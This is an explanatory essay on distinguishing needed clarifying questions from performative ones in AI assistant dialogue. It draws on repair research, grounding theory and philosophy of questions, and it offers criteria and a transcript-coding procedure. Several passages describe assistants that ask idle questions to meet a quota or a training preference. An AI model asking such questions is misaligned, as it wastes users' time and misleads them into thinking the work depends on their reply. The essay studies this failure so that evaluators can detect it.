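# Telling genuine clarification apart from performative questioning in AI dialogue

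## What does a clarifying question do in a conversation?

A clarifying question is one that someone asks before acting on another person's request, to settle what that person means or wants. Waiters, doctors and colleagues often ask them, and so do AI assistants. These assistants are programs built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a piece of writing. Sociologists and linguists have studied clarifying questions between people since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for studying them in AI dialogue comes from that work.

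Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to her calendar to move her meeting with Anna to Thursday. The calendar has two meetings with Anna, a budget review and a job interview, so the assistant asks which one she means. It needs the answer to do the job properly, and she can give it in a word or two. Now suppose another user pastes in a paragraph with three obvious typos and asks for corrections, and the assistant asks who the intended readers are. The assistant will correct the same three words whatever he replies, so the question only takes up a minute of his time.

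The wording of a question does not show whether the assistant needs the answer. For example, an assistant correcting a paragraph may ask who will read it. If the paragraph mixes "colour" with "color", the assistant needs the answer to know which spelling to keep. But a model may also ask because its training or a written rule favours asking. The question can then be performative, meaning that its purpose is to show that the model asked, whatever the answer. An evaluator who sees only the question often cannot tell which reason applied.

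### The repair sequence

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of natural talk turn by turn, treat many clarifying questions as part of a wider practice called repair, the ways speakers fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the founding description in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They called it "repair" rather than "correction" because speakers often go back over talk in which nobody could hear a mistake, and often let audible mistakes pass. They concluded that anything a person says can in principle be subject to repair. This makes it hard to judge a clarifying question from outside, because a request that looks clear to a third party can still have puzzled the person who received it.

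When the listener starts the repair, it usually runs over three turns. Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014), in *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages*, give an example from one of their recordings. A speaker mentions that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy (the trouble source), the listener asks "Who?" (the repair initiator), and the speaker repeats "Sibbie's sister" (the repair solution). The listener then says "Oh really?" and the talk goes on. They number the turns outwards from the initiator because it both points back to the trouble and calls for a certain kind of reply.

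Listeners do not rush to ask for clarification. Speakers repair most of their own slips first, and Schegloff and his co-authors noticed that listeners wait for the end of the turn, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker one more chance to do so. Dingemanse and Enfield (2015), in *Other-initiated repair across languages*, report a later measurement for English, in which repair initiators most often came after a gap of about 800 milliseconds, compared with an average of 300 for answers to yes-or-no questions. Listeners also use the gap to work out what the speaker meant, so they have typically tried to manage without asking before they ask.

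The 1977 paper lists five English formats for the initiator, from "Huh?" to "You mean" followed by a guess. The list is hard to apply to other languages, partly because it sorts some formats by their wording and others by the reply they call for. Dingemanse and Enfield replaced it with three types, based on whether the initiator locates the trouble and whether it requests a solution or offers one.

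| Type | Example | Where it places the trouble | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Somewhere in the last turn | Repetition, perhaps with clarification |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | In one part of the turn | Repetition or specification of that part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | In one part, with a candidate answer | Confirmation or correction |

A rarer format, close to the restricted offer, gives the speaker a choice. In an Italian recording, one person mentions ten photographs and the other asks, "his or someone else's?" The calendar assistant's question about Anna has the same format.

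Schegloff and his co-authors thought people prefer the more exact formats, and part of their evidence was that listeners break off a weak initiator to produce a stronger one. In one example, a speaker says he is staying "just til uh Monday". The listener begins to repeat "Til", stops, and instead asks whether he means a week from tomorrow, which he does.

"Monday" in that exchange is ambiguous because it could mean tomorrow or eight days off, and the listener has to know which one the speaker intends. A request can also be underspecified, meaning that its words are clear but leave out something the listener needs in order to carry it out as the person wants. An announcement can have the same kind of gap. In another exchange from the 1977 paper, a man says that some people are having a garage sale, and a woman asks "Where" because he hasn't given the place. Dingemanse and Enfield call such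 initiators external, and found that all the restricted formats can be used this way.

The difference between ambiguous and underspecified requests matters for judging questions. When a request is ambiguous, an evaluator can usually list its possible readings and check whether a question chooses between them. An underspecified request leaves out an unlimited number of details, most of them unimportant. Someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant table may not mention the party size or the colour of the tablecloth, but of these the assistant needs only the party size. Nearly every request is incomplete in this sense, so a model that habitually asks questions can always find something to ask about.

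### How often people ask, and at what cost

Until 2015, most of the evidence came from English. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) then compared twelve languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Russian, Lao, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. The researchers filmed families and friends in ordinary conversation, about four hours per language. They took ten-minute stretches from as many different conversations as they could and coded every case in which a listener started a repair. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, the three types accounted for 92% of cases on average.

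When people ask for clarification, they tend to make the most specific request they can, which Dingemanse and colleagues call the principle of specificity. In undisturbed conditions, the estimated probability that a request would be an open one, such as "Huh?", was 39%. It rose to 78% when there was noise during the unclear turn, and to 76% when talk overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. If an open request had already failed to clear things up, the probability that the next one would also be open was only 17%. Specific requests shift work from the person who answers to the person who asks. Open requests averaged 3.7 characters, while restricted offers, which propose an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, averaged 13.0. The more specific the request, the shorter the reply was relative to the original turn.

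Repair is also short, because the listener asks only about what they have not understood. On average, a question and its answer together were about as long as the single turn they fixed. They were 1.7 times as long as turns picked at random, so the match is not explained by turns being short in general.

People say "Huh?" mostly when something has interfered with their hearing or attention. "Could you tell me more about what you're looking for?" is in effect a polite "Huh?", so if assistants behaved like people in this respect, they would rarely respond to a typed request with such a vague question. Vagueness is only a hint that a question is idle, though, because specific questions can be idle too, like the one about who would read the paragraph with three typing errors.

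The rate of one question every 1.4 minutes comes from relaxed talk among people who know each other well, with cooking and games going on around them, so assistants should not treat it as a natural rate to aim at. Dingemanse and Enfield explain that the analysts counted a turn as a repair initiator if the other speaker treated it as one. They left out cases such as a Dutch listener's "Really?", which the storyteller took as a comment on how remarkable the story was. They kept a Lao speaker's astonished "A hundred million?!", because the other person confirmed the figure, but marked it as also expressing surprise. This procedure is sensible for studying conversation, but it classifies a question by the reply it receives, and a cooperative person will answer an idle question too. The 2,053 cases therefore do not establish that every asker lacked the answer.

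### How much understanding is enough

Research on repair describes how listeners ask for clarification. Research on common ground is more useful for explaining when a listener understands well enough to stop asking. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who has studied the subject for decades, uses the term in *Common Ground* (2025) for everything that people know, believe, perceive or assume and also believe they have in common. In his example, two tennis players have to assume that they share the rules.

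Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that what a speaker says joins the common ground only once speaker and listener have together established that the listener understood it. Clark and Brennan (1991) give an example in *Grounding in Communication*. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers that they do not. Until she answered, the two of them could not assume that she had understood his question.

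Clark and Brennan point out that understanding is never perfect, so people aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion, and it is higher when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two men, Don and Michael, with an appointment at a restaurant. If Don is going to be at the bar anyway, and it hardly matters whether Michael turns up on time, Don needs less evidence that the message got through.

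Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question, because some uncertainty always remains. An assistant writing a birthday rhyme for a colleague can proceed with very little information, because a poor rhyme is easy to replace. An assistant deleting old files from a shared folder should first find out what "old" means. The same ambiguity can justify a question in the second case but not in the first, so judging whether a question is idle requires considering the purpose of the task and the consequences of a mistake as well as the wording.

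Failing to ask a question can also be a mistake. If the assistant guesses, the user may notice the error in the response and correct it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026), a paper on repair in dialogue with language models, uses the standard term "third-position repair" for when the original speaker clarifies after seeing from the reply that something went wrong. However, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites 2016 work by Corti and Gillespie reporting that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Abbaschian also imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the graver reading, and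 nothing in its letter shows that it made a choice. This hypothetical illustrates why a method for weeding out empty questions would be useless if it merely favoured models that never ask.

### Repairing a request and gathering what the response needs

A request calls for a response, and conversation analysts refer to the two turns as an adjacency pair. A clarifying question comes between them and delays the response. Schegloff's textbook *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007) has a chapter on these inserted questions and distinguishes those about the request from those that prepare for the response.

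The backward-looking kind of clarifying question is repair. In an example from Marrese (2023), *Insert expansion (sequence)*, Betty asks Marcia whether she met Mrs Kelly for the first time last night. Marcia asks "Met whom?", Betty repeats the name, and Marcia says yes. Marcia could not answer at first because she had not caught the name.

The usual example of the forward-looking kind is a refused sale. A customer asks for a bottle of beer, the server asks "Are you twenty one?", the customer says no, and so the server says no. Marrese (2023), in *Pre-second insert expansion (sequence)*, takes the exchange from Merritt's 1976 work. The server had heard and understood the order but couldn't respond without knowing whether the customer had reached twenty-one, the legal drinking age in the United States. In another of Marrese's examples, a woman needs directions to a friend's house, and the friend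 asks which part of town she lives in because the route depends on the starting point.

Most of the questions that AI assistants ask look more like the server's than like Marcia's, partly because the conversation is typed. In their 2014 comparison, Dingemanse and colleagues use four levels of understanding, each of which depends on the one before. The listener has to notice that someone is addressing them, identify the words, understand what they mean, and consider the action that the speaker is proposing. In speech, trouble can arise at any level. *CoPrUS* (2024), a method for adding misunderstandings and their repair to written booking dialogues, assumes that nothing should go wrong at the first two levels in typed dialogue, because the user can always see the earlier messages. A model that receives the request as text likewise has no need to ask "Sorry?" or "Met whom?" It sometimes has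 to ask what the user meant, as with the two meetings with Anna, but more often it asks for information missing from the request, such as the budget for a trip or the programming language for a script.

The boundary between these two kinds of question is not sharp. When someone asks for a table on Friday, the reply "For how many people?" could be an external repair initiator, like the "Where." about the garage sale, or a question that gathers what the booking needs. Both kinds are clarifying questions because both help settle what the person wants. The server's question about age is a borderline case, because the server uses the answer to decide whether to serve the beer but learns nothing new about the order.

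Repair research therefore carries over to AI assistants only in part, because the comparative evidence is mostly about backward-looking questions. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, looked for Schegloff's patterns in twelve languages. They required three clear examples of each pattern per language, but accepted one for forward-looking inserted questions because these were so rare in informal talk. According to Marrese, forward-looking questions come in strings in service encounters. Someone who takes an emergency call has to find out where the caller is and how serious the situation is before deciding what to do. An assistant is more like that call-taker than like a friend at dinner, so the fact that repair takes little effort among friends is weak evidence that answering an assistant's questions will too. Forward-looking questions don't repair a particular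 turn, so they have no obvious end point. The call-taker stops when the answers no longer affect the decision. When a model replies to a one-line request with five questions, the number alone doesn't show how many it needed to ask.

*Iris* (2017), an agent for complex tasks, drew directly on conversation analysis. Its designers observed that existing agents already used clarification requests, the most common inserted question between people, but did not support the second most common, which they called dependent questions. They added support for these by letting one command wait for the result of another. In a hand-built system like Iris, the designer decides when the agent should ask a question.

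### How a language model comes to ask

In a modern assistant, much of that decision comes from training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of text. Developers then commonly train it further by giving each of its responses a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward usually depends on what the model wrote, regardless of why it wrote it. If the scorer cannot tell a needed question from an idle one, both receive the same reward.

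People can score responses, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's response by following written instructions. When the response is a question, somebody also has to answer it. In large-scale training and testing, this is often done by a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a given aim. For the request about Anna, the developers might tell the simulated user that she means the job interview, and have it share that only if the assistant asks.

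## What separates a genuine question from a performative one?

Philosophers of language often start from John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), which holds that someone who sincerely asks a question lacks the answer and wants it. Searle classed asking as a form of requesting. *Questions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he distinguished real questions, where the speaker requests information, from exam questions, where the speaker requests that the other person display their knowledge.

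Everyday speech supports the idea that people who ask a question don't know the answer. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, points out that "It's snowing, but is it snowing?" sounds incoherent, while "I believe that it's snowing, but is it snowing?" does not. People also object when someone asks what they already know ("Why do you ask?! You know the answer!"). Such a question can mislead the listener into thinking the asker doesn't know. An idle question from an assistant can mislead in a similar way, because the user assumes that the work depends on the reply and answers carefully.

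Exam questions follow different rules. A teacher may ask when Caesar crossed the Rubicon while knowing the date. Gaszczyk proposes that the asker of an exam question must have access to the answer and must not yet know "officially", or on the record, whether the other person has it. A teacher who heard a pupil give the right date in class still has to ask for it in the exam.

In a survey published in 2021, the philosopher Lani Watson asked people whether short scenes about a teacher named Sarah contained a question. About five or six thousand people judged each scene. When Sarah asks her colleagues how many countries there are because she wants to know, 95% of respondents said there was a question. When she sets out ten pencils, takes two away and asks a pupil how many are left, 84% said so. In another scene, Sarah asks a rude colleague what he thought of a suggestion made at a meeting he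 missed. She knows he hasn't read the minutes and wants to expose him in front of the others, and 62% said this was a question. Only 38% said there was a question when she mutters "how are you" to a colleague she dislikes.

Watson concluded that asking a genuine question means seeking information. In *On asking*, Flamini (2026) objects that the scene with the minutes doesn't fit. Watson replies that Sarah does seek information there, to embarrass her colleague. But by the same reasoning, she seeks information when she mutters "how are you" to be polite, and most respondents didn't count that as a question. Flamini argues that a speaker asks a real question only if they are trying to get the other person to answer it. The question is sincere if the speaker wants the answer in order to settle something they are wondering about, or wants to make someone else wonder about it.

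This test works well for telling questions from greetings, but it is too lenient for judging an assistant. When an assistant asks who will read a paragraph with three typing errors, the question invites an answer and usually gets one, although the assistant has no use for the answer.

### Four conditions

A clarifying question comes before an action, so an evaluator can judge it by what the answer would contribute to that action. A question is a genuine clarification if it meets four conditions:

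1. More than one course of action is open to the asker.
2. The answer is not already in the context, meaning the conversation so far and any records the asker can easily consult.
3. The person can supply the answer.
4. Different plausible answers would lead to actions different enough to justify the cost of asking.

Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributes. Suppose an assistant has to book a particular train for a traveller, and only one seat is left. It asks whether he prefers a window or an aisle. He hasn't said, and he could easily answer, but he will get the same seat either way. The requirement that answers lead to different actions already excludes this question, because only one action is possible. Checking separately whether the assistant had a choice is still useful, because an evaluator can often do that from the list of tools and permissions, without imagining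 any replies.

Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday at seven, and the assistant asks how many people are coming. If he replied "six", the assistant would book for six, so the answer could affect the booking. The question is still idle because he has already given the number. Gaszczyk gives a similar example in which one person asks whether there is milk in the fridge, the other points out that the asker went shopping yesterday, and the asker apologises for forgetting. That asker was sincere, and by Searle's conditions did nothing wrong. The second condition is stricter than Searle's because it concerns what is in the context, whether or not the asker has noticed it. It is harder to apply when the answer is somewhere in four thousand old emails, because the user may prefer a short question to a long search.

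The third condition fails when the question is good but the user can't answer it. A homeowner wants to clear an error code on her boiler, and the assistant asks which version of the control software it runs. The versions need different fixes, but she has no way to find out which one she has. The assistant could ask for the year printed on the label instead, or explain both fixes. People may also be unable to answer because they haven't made up their minds. Someone who wants a logo may not know which style she prefers until she sees a few drafts.

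The fourth condition excludes asking who will read the paragraph with three typing errors. Groenendijk and Stokhof's (1984) theory of meaning helps make this condition more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it treats a question as a partition, which sorts all possible situations into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. "Who will read this?" sorts them by readership. An evaluator can also sort them by what the assistant ought to do in each. With the three typing errors, this second sorting produces only one group, because the assistant should correct the same words for any reader. An answer can be useful only if the question separates situations that call for different actions.

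Some replies fall outside the groups. An assistant that asks "Which meeting with Anna?" assumes that the user means one of the two in her calendar, but she may reply that she meant her call with Hannah. Philosophers call this a corrective answer, and most do not count it as a direct answer. It may still be the most valuable reply for an assistant, so an evaluator who lists the plausible answers should include it.

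Even when answers lead to different actions, the question may not be worth the user's time. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of the question to the user. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose moving the wrong meeting would waste ten minutes of the user's time and answering a question would take her fifteen seconds. If she is equally likely to mean either meeting, guessing wastes five minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If an earlier message makes it 98% likely that she means the job interview, guessing wastes twelve seconds on average, so the assistant should move the interview and tell her it did. Evaluators won't have exact figures for most requests, so they have to use rough estimates.

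### Motive and effect

The four conditions cover the situation and how the answer is used, but not the asker's motive. A question is performative because of why it was asked, so "genuine" and "performative" are not exact opposites. An assistant that asks only to meet a required number of questions may still learn something it needs, and one that asks because it lacks the answer may gain nothing from asking.

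| | The answer helps | The answer does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant asks to get the answer** | It finds two meetings with Anna and asks which one to move. | It overlooks the words "for four" and asks how many people are coming. |
| **The assistant asks to meet a quota** | It has to ask one question per booking, so it asks when the traveller's passport expires. The date falls before the trip. | It has to ask one question per task, so it asks who will read the paragraph before correcting three typing errors. |

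An evaluator can observe much of a question's effect by checking whether the answer was already in the conversation and what the assistant did with the reply. But they cannot see the motive in a single exchange. For people, motive is about what they want, and Flamini describes the sincere asker as someone with a question open in their mind. People disagree about whether a language model has any such state. Without settling that, an evaluator can study what the model's asking depends on, for example whether it stops asking once the request includes the missing detail, though this requires many exchanges.

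The two errors in the table also need different remedies. The assistant that overlooked "for four" has to get better at reading requests. The other assistant asked about readers to meet its quota, so its developers have to change the rule.

### The same words can do different jobs

Research on human conversation suggests that searching for particular wording would be an unreliable way for an evaluator to find performative questions. In *Practices and Actions*, Schegloff (1997) started from about 1,350 candidate cases of listeners initiating repair and looked closely at those he had to exclude. They contained familiar repair initiators such as "Huh?", "What?" and "What do you mean?", but the speakers were using them to do something else.

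In one recording, Grace asks Pat where a certain place is, and Pat teases her by laughing instead of answering. Grace says "Huh?", and Pat tells her that it is down by the ocean. Grace heard the laugh clearly and was pressing for an answer. In another recording, a young man says "Excuse me?" straight after a sneeze. He has missed part of what his relatives are asking him to fetch, but he uses a separate "What?" to find out.

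A question can also express surprise. Vivian and Shane are hosting a dinner, and when Vivian tells everyone that she gave their guest Michael the biggest piece of chicken, Shane says "What?" Schegloff takes this as an expression of shock and outrage. The others respond to it that way, and nobody repeats the remark for Shane.

People often use "What do you mean?" to challenge what someone has said. When Clara recommends a salve for her sister's feet, her sister objects that according to the label it is not therapeutic. Clara replies, "Whaddiyuh mean uh-th-uh doctors use it". People who want an explanation tend to follow the phrase with the other person's words, as when a guest asks a weaver what she means by saying that a piece "wove itself". Clara follows it with her own reason for disagreeing. But this difference isn't a reliable test, because some challengers add nothing to the phrase.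 When a woman falls over and her friend jokes that she never spilled a drop, she just protests, "Whaddiyuh mean!"

Schegloff set aside a related group of cases in which the speaker really does initiate repair but also uses it to express doubt or disagreement. These cases matter for AI dialogue because they show that one question can serve two purposes. An assistant's question may both make it look attentive and obtain a detail it needs. Kendrick (2015) later examined the same boundary between genuine repair initiations and turns that only resemble them, using a corpus of video-recorded English conversations.

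The reply doesn't show whether a question was genuine either. A police dispatcher repeats an address as "Four six nine South Hampton?", and the caller corrects it to "One six nine". A man booking a round of golf repeats "One thirty?", and the clerk confirms the time. Some researchers doubted that exchanges like the second were repair, since nothing had gone wrong. Schegloff answered that the two exchanges differ only in how they turned out. The golfer could not have known beforehand that he had heard correctly. An evaluator should therefore judge a question by what the asker knew at the time, because a check that finds no error may still have been worth making.

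People can also mistake a real question for a ritual. At a family dinner, a girl asks, "May I please have some more?" Her mother asks, "Some more what?" and the girl answers, "Please." She takes the question as a reminder to say "please", although she has already said it. Users who have been asked many empty questions might likewise dismiss a necessary one as a formality.

### When people have to ask

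Many people ask questions because their job requires it. In *Constituting and maintaining activities across sequences*, Heritage and Sorjonen (1994) studied questions that begin with "and" in informal medical encounters. A nurse working through a form might say, "And do you have any allergies?" The "and" links the question to the ones before it and marks it as the next routine item on an agenda. Heritage and Sorjonen contrast such questions with contingent or follow-up questions, which a speaker asks because of something that has just come up.

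The "and" in the nurse's question about allergies helps the patient recognize that it comes from a list and that nothing she said has caused alarm. An assistant working from a hidden checklist may give no such sign, so its user may assume that something in the request was unclear. Questions from a list still serve a purpose. The nurse needs information that the patient has, and a doctor may choose a different drug because of it.

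Survey interviewers have even less freedom. In a standardized survey, they read every respondent the same questions in the same words so that the answers will be comparable. Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, say this procedure relies on ordinary conversation but suppresses crucial elements of it, including the chance to discuss what a question means. Conrad and Schober (2000) draw on research into how people establish common ground to argue for an alternative, conversational interviewing, in which the interviewer and respondent can have that discussion.

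In *Survey interviews as talk in interaction*, Schegloff accepts much of Suchman and Jordan's description but warns against trying to remove or neutralize the interactional side of interviews. He also notes that many other encounters, such as taking a medical history, center on filling out a form.

Survey interviews also show that the four conditions should be refined slightly to count the actions of whoever will use the answer, who need not be the person asking. An interviewer will usually go on to the next question whatever the respondent says, but the answer still affects what the survey's analysts report. Similarly, an assistant that fills in an intake form for a clinic asks a genuine question about allergies if the staff will act on the reply, but the question is idle, however sensible it looks, if nobody ever reads that field.

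In 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a purer case of asking without need, a demonstration in which people began without warning to question the meaning of plain remarks. Someone who mentioned having a flat tire was asked "What do you mean you had a flat tire" and answered, "What do you mean, 'what do you mean?'" The pointlessness of the questions may have annoyed people, but Schegloff offers another possible reason for the reaction. Nearly all of Garfinkel's examples use "What do you mean", which also serves as a challenge, so the listeners may have heard hostility as well as a request to explain the obvious.

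The consequences can be much worse when the person answering needs help quickly. Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) analyse one such call to an emergency service in *When words fail*, and Park recounts it in *The simple words that saves lives*. In Dallas in 1984, a distressed man phoned because his elderly mother had stopped breathing or was struggling to breathe. He and the dispatcher argued about her condition for several minutes. Both grew increasingly frustrated, and he would not give straight answers to many of the questions. Yet according to Park, he had given enough information to set off a full-scale response.

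Once a dispatcher knows enough to send help, another question about the patient's condition uses time the patient may not have. Whalen and colleagues trace the failure to how the two speakers built the conversation together, rather than to one person's bad choice of words. Each turn affected how the other speaker heard the next.

*Something really weird has happened* (2015) examines another emergency call with a tragic outcome. Details such as who the caller was, where she was and how she was involved repeatedly obscured the possible danger. A call-taker may need all of these details, and the caller's location is usually essential, but asking for them one by one can still do harm if it obscures how urgent the call is. Each of these studies covers a single call, so they show how such a failure can develop but not how often it happens. They suggest that an evaluator should judge a series of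 questions as a whole, because each question may seem reasonable on its own.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the old files from a shared folder, and the assistant finds 212 files and asks whether to go ahead. The assistant is almost certain that she will say yes, so it may already have the answer. Gaszczyk reports that philosophers disagree about whether people who double-check know the answer. Some hold that they don't really know it, while others hold that they do and that people may therefore ask about things they know.

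We can reach a verdict from the four conditions without settling that dispute. If there is a 2% chance that the list is wrong and replacing the files would take five hours, deleting without asking wastes an average of six minutes, far more than a quick confirmation would take. Gaszczyk's idea of official knowledge, though devised for exams, also helps here. The user's wishes may be obvious, but she has not yet given permission on the record for these files.

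Asking her to confirm can still become performative. The question is pointless if she has just approved the same list, and nearly pointless if she can restore the files with one click. It also fails if the assistant shows her only the number of files, 212, because she can't confirm a list she hasn't seen.

Sarah, a tutor, asks a pupil how many pencils are on the table. She already knows, so by Searle's account she is asking an exam question. She may want to find out whether he can subtract, which she doesn't know and which may affect her next explanation. She may instead want to get him thinking, which Flamini also counts as sincere. The question can do that even if she learns nothing from his reply.

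Neither version is a clarifying question, because Sarah is not trying to find out what the pupil wants. An evaluator counting empty clarifying questions should leave both out. "Which step did you get stuck on?" is a clarifying question, and the evaluator should count it as empty if the tutor gives the same explanation whatever the pupil answers.

An assistant that opens with "How are you?" to build rapport is unlikely to mislead anyone, since people know the convention. Asking "What drew you to this topic?" before summarizing an article would be more misleading if the answer won't affect the summary, because the question looks like part of the work and the user may well believe that the assistant needs the reply. Even a greeting can produce useful information. If the user answers that she has an exam in an hour, the assistant can keep the summary short.

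Assistants often end a response with an offer such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" This comes after the assistant has acted, so it doesn't clarify the original request. As a question about the next action, it easily meets most of the conditions. The assistant could make the table or not, the user hasn't said whether she wants one, she can say so, and her answer decides what happens. But ignoring the offer has the same result as declining it, and she can ask for a table unprompted. The offer is therefore mainly useful for telling her about an option she might not have thought of. An assistant that ends every response this way will often offer things she already knows about or doesn't want.

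Clark made a related distinction in a 1979 model of indirect requests. Someone who hears "Do you know the time?" may take the literal question seriously and reply, "Yes, I do, it's six", or treat it as pro forma and say only, "It's six". Users can likewise read a closing offer as a real question or as a polite way of finishing.

Some closing offers are worse than superfluous because they make unfinished work look like an extra service. For example, an assistant might leave the sources out of a summary and then ask whether the user would like them, when she had already asked for them in her request.

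## What can a transcript show about whether a question was needed?

An evaluator often has only a transcript to work from. Conversation analysts are in a similar position, since they can't see what the people in a recording were thinking. One of their main methods is to judge a turn by the turn that follows it.

### The next-turn proof procedure

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, studied how people decide who speaks next. They noticed that taking turns also shows people how they were understood. To answer a question, a listener has to recognize it as one, so the answer shows the first speaker how the listener understood it, and the speaker can correct any misunderstanding. Analysts can use the same evidence to check their own reading of a turn, which the paper calls a "proof procedure" and which someone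 studying a novel can't do.

In *Next-turn proof procedure*, Van Burgsteden (2023) explains the method with a remark about the weather. One speaker says it's a beautiful day out, "isn't it?", and the other replies, "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The remark could be a request for confirmation or an invitation to give an opinion. The reply confirms it and adds an opinion, so the second speaker evidently heard more than a request for confirmation.

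The user's reply to a clarifying question shows how the user understood the question, and the next response shows how the assistant used that reply. If the response is wrong, the user can still object, so the turn after it is worth reading too. Schegloff, in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes such late repair as the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides.

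The word "proof" is too strong. Van Burgsteden reports Schegloff's warning that a listener's understanding does not settle what a turn meant, since a turn has a meaning even if nobody replies. People also avoid answering questions. In one cross-examination, a lawyer suggests that a witness knew the defendant was interested in her, and she replies that the defendant asked how she had been. She neither confirms nor denies the suggestion, and she resists the conclusion the lawyer wants the court to draw. An analyst who relied on her reply alone would misjudge what the lawyer was asking.

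People answer unnecessary questions too, so to judge whether a question was needed, an evaluator has to read what came before it as well as the answer.

### A coding procedure for AI dialogue

The method can be adapted for AI dialogue as five checks, which a coder applies to each clarifying question in a transcript.

| Check | Where to look | Evidence that the question was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the coder locate a trouble source? | The user's request | Some words have two plausible readings, or the request lacks a detail that the task requires |
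| Is the question as specific as the context allows? | The question, next to the request | It names the problem and offers candidate answers if the context suggests any |
| Had the user already given the answer? | Everything before the question, including files the assistant could open | The answer is not there |
| Does the user treat the question as reasonable? | The user's reply | The user answers or corrects a wrong guess, without "as I said" or "it doesn't matter" |
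| Does the assistant's next turn use the answer? | The assistant's response | Something in it depends on the answer and on nothing earlier |

Adding the results into a score would be a mistake, because a question the user had already answered was unnecessary however specific it was. A vague question may be a clumsy attempt to get something the assistant needs. The check for an earlier answer is probably the most reliable, because a coder who finds one can point to the line. This check requires the coder to see everything the assistant saw, including any hidden instructions and stored notes about the user.

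Coders first have to agree on which questions are clarifying questions, which is difficult. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers labelled 108 messages. Much of their early disagreement was about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, which asks for more information about something already understood. After discussion and relabelling, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

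In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) pass on a simple test for identifying clarifications. The coder puts "O.K." in front of the question, and if the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. "O.K. Do you mean Friday?" sounds odd because "O.K." suggests that the speaker has already understood. The test works for questions about what the user has already said, but it would miss many of the clarifying questions that assistants ask. "O.K. For how many people?" sounds natural, for example, so coders of AI dialogue should instead check whether the assistant asks the question before acting.

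### Two invented transcripts

Suppose a teacher uses an assistant that can open her old letters. In line 1 of the first transcript, she asks it to write to parents about a museum trip on 12 June and tell them to drop the children off "at the usual time". In line 2, the assistant says that her March letter gave 8:15 and her May letter gave 8:40, and asks which to use. In line 3, she replies, "8:15, we're going by coach again." Line 4 is the letter, with drop-off at 8:15.

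The trouble source in line 1 is "the usual time", and the coder can confirm from the two letters that it has two readings. In line 2, the assistant identifies the problem and offers both times, which is about as specific as the question could be. Line 1 does not contain the answer, but the coder should also look for it elsewhere. If the teacher's files included a coach booking for 12 June, the assistant might have worked out the time from that. In line 3, the teacher answers without complaint, and her remark about the coach suggests she can see why the assistant asked. The time in line 4 also appears in the March letter, but only line 3 establishes that it applies to this trip.

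In the second transcript, the assistant has an instruction to ask something before every writing task. In line 1, the teacher asks for a short, friendly letter about the trip on 12 June, with drop-off at 8:15 and a reminder to bring a packed lunch. In line 2, the assistant asks what tone she wants and roughly how many families will get the letter. In line 3, she replies, "Friendly please, and about thirty." In line 4, the assistant writes a short, friendly letter with the date, the time and the reminder.

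Line 1 has no obvious trouble source. Line 2 contains two questions, which the coder should treat separately because they were unnecessary for different reasons. The teacher had already specified the tone. She hadn't given the number of families, but the letter would be the same for thirty as for three hundred. Line 3 doesn't show whether the questions were needed, because she answers as politely as in the first transcript. The letter in line 4 is friendly, but the teacher had already asked for that in line 1, and nothing in the letter depends on the number thirty.

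A coder who read only the teacher's replies would judge all three questions to be needed. If the teacher had replied "Friendly, as I said", the coder could have seen that she had already specified the tone, but many users wouldn't bother to point that out.

### How often people and models ask

In the first large comparisons, researchers counted questions without judging whether each was needed. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own version from the preceding conversation. They then used GPT-4 to label grounding acts, meaning clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

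GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than human turns. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, compared with 0.6% for the model. Human supporters asked for it in 3.1% of their turns, and the model never did.

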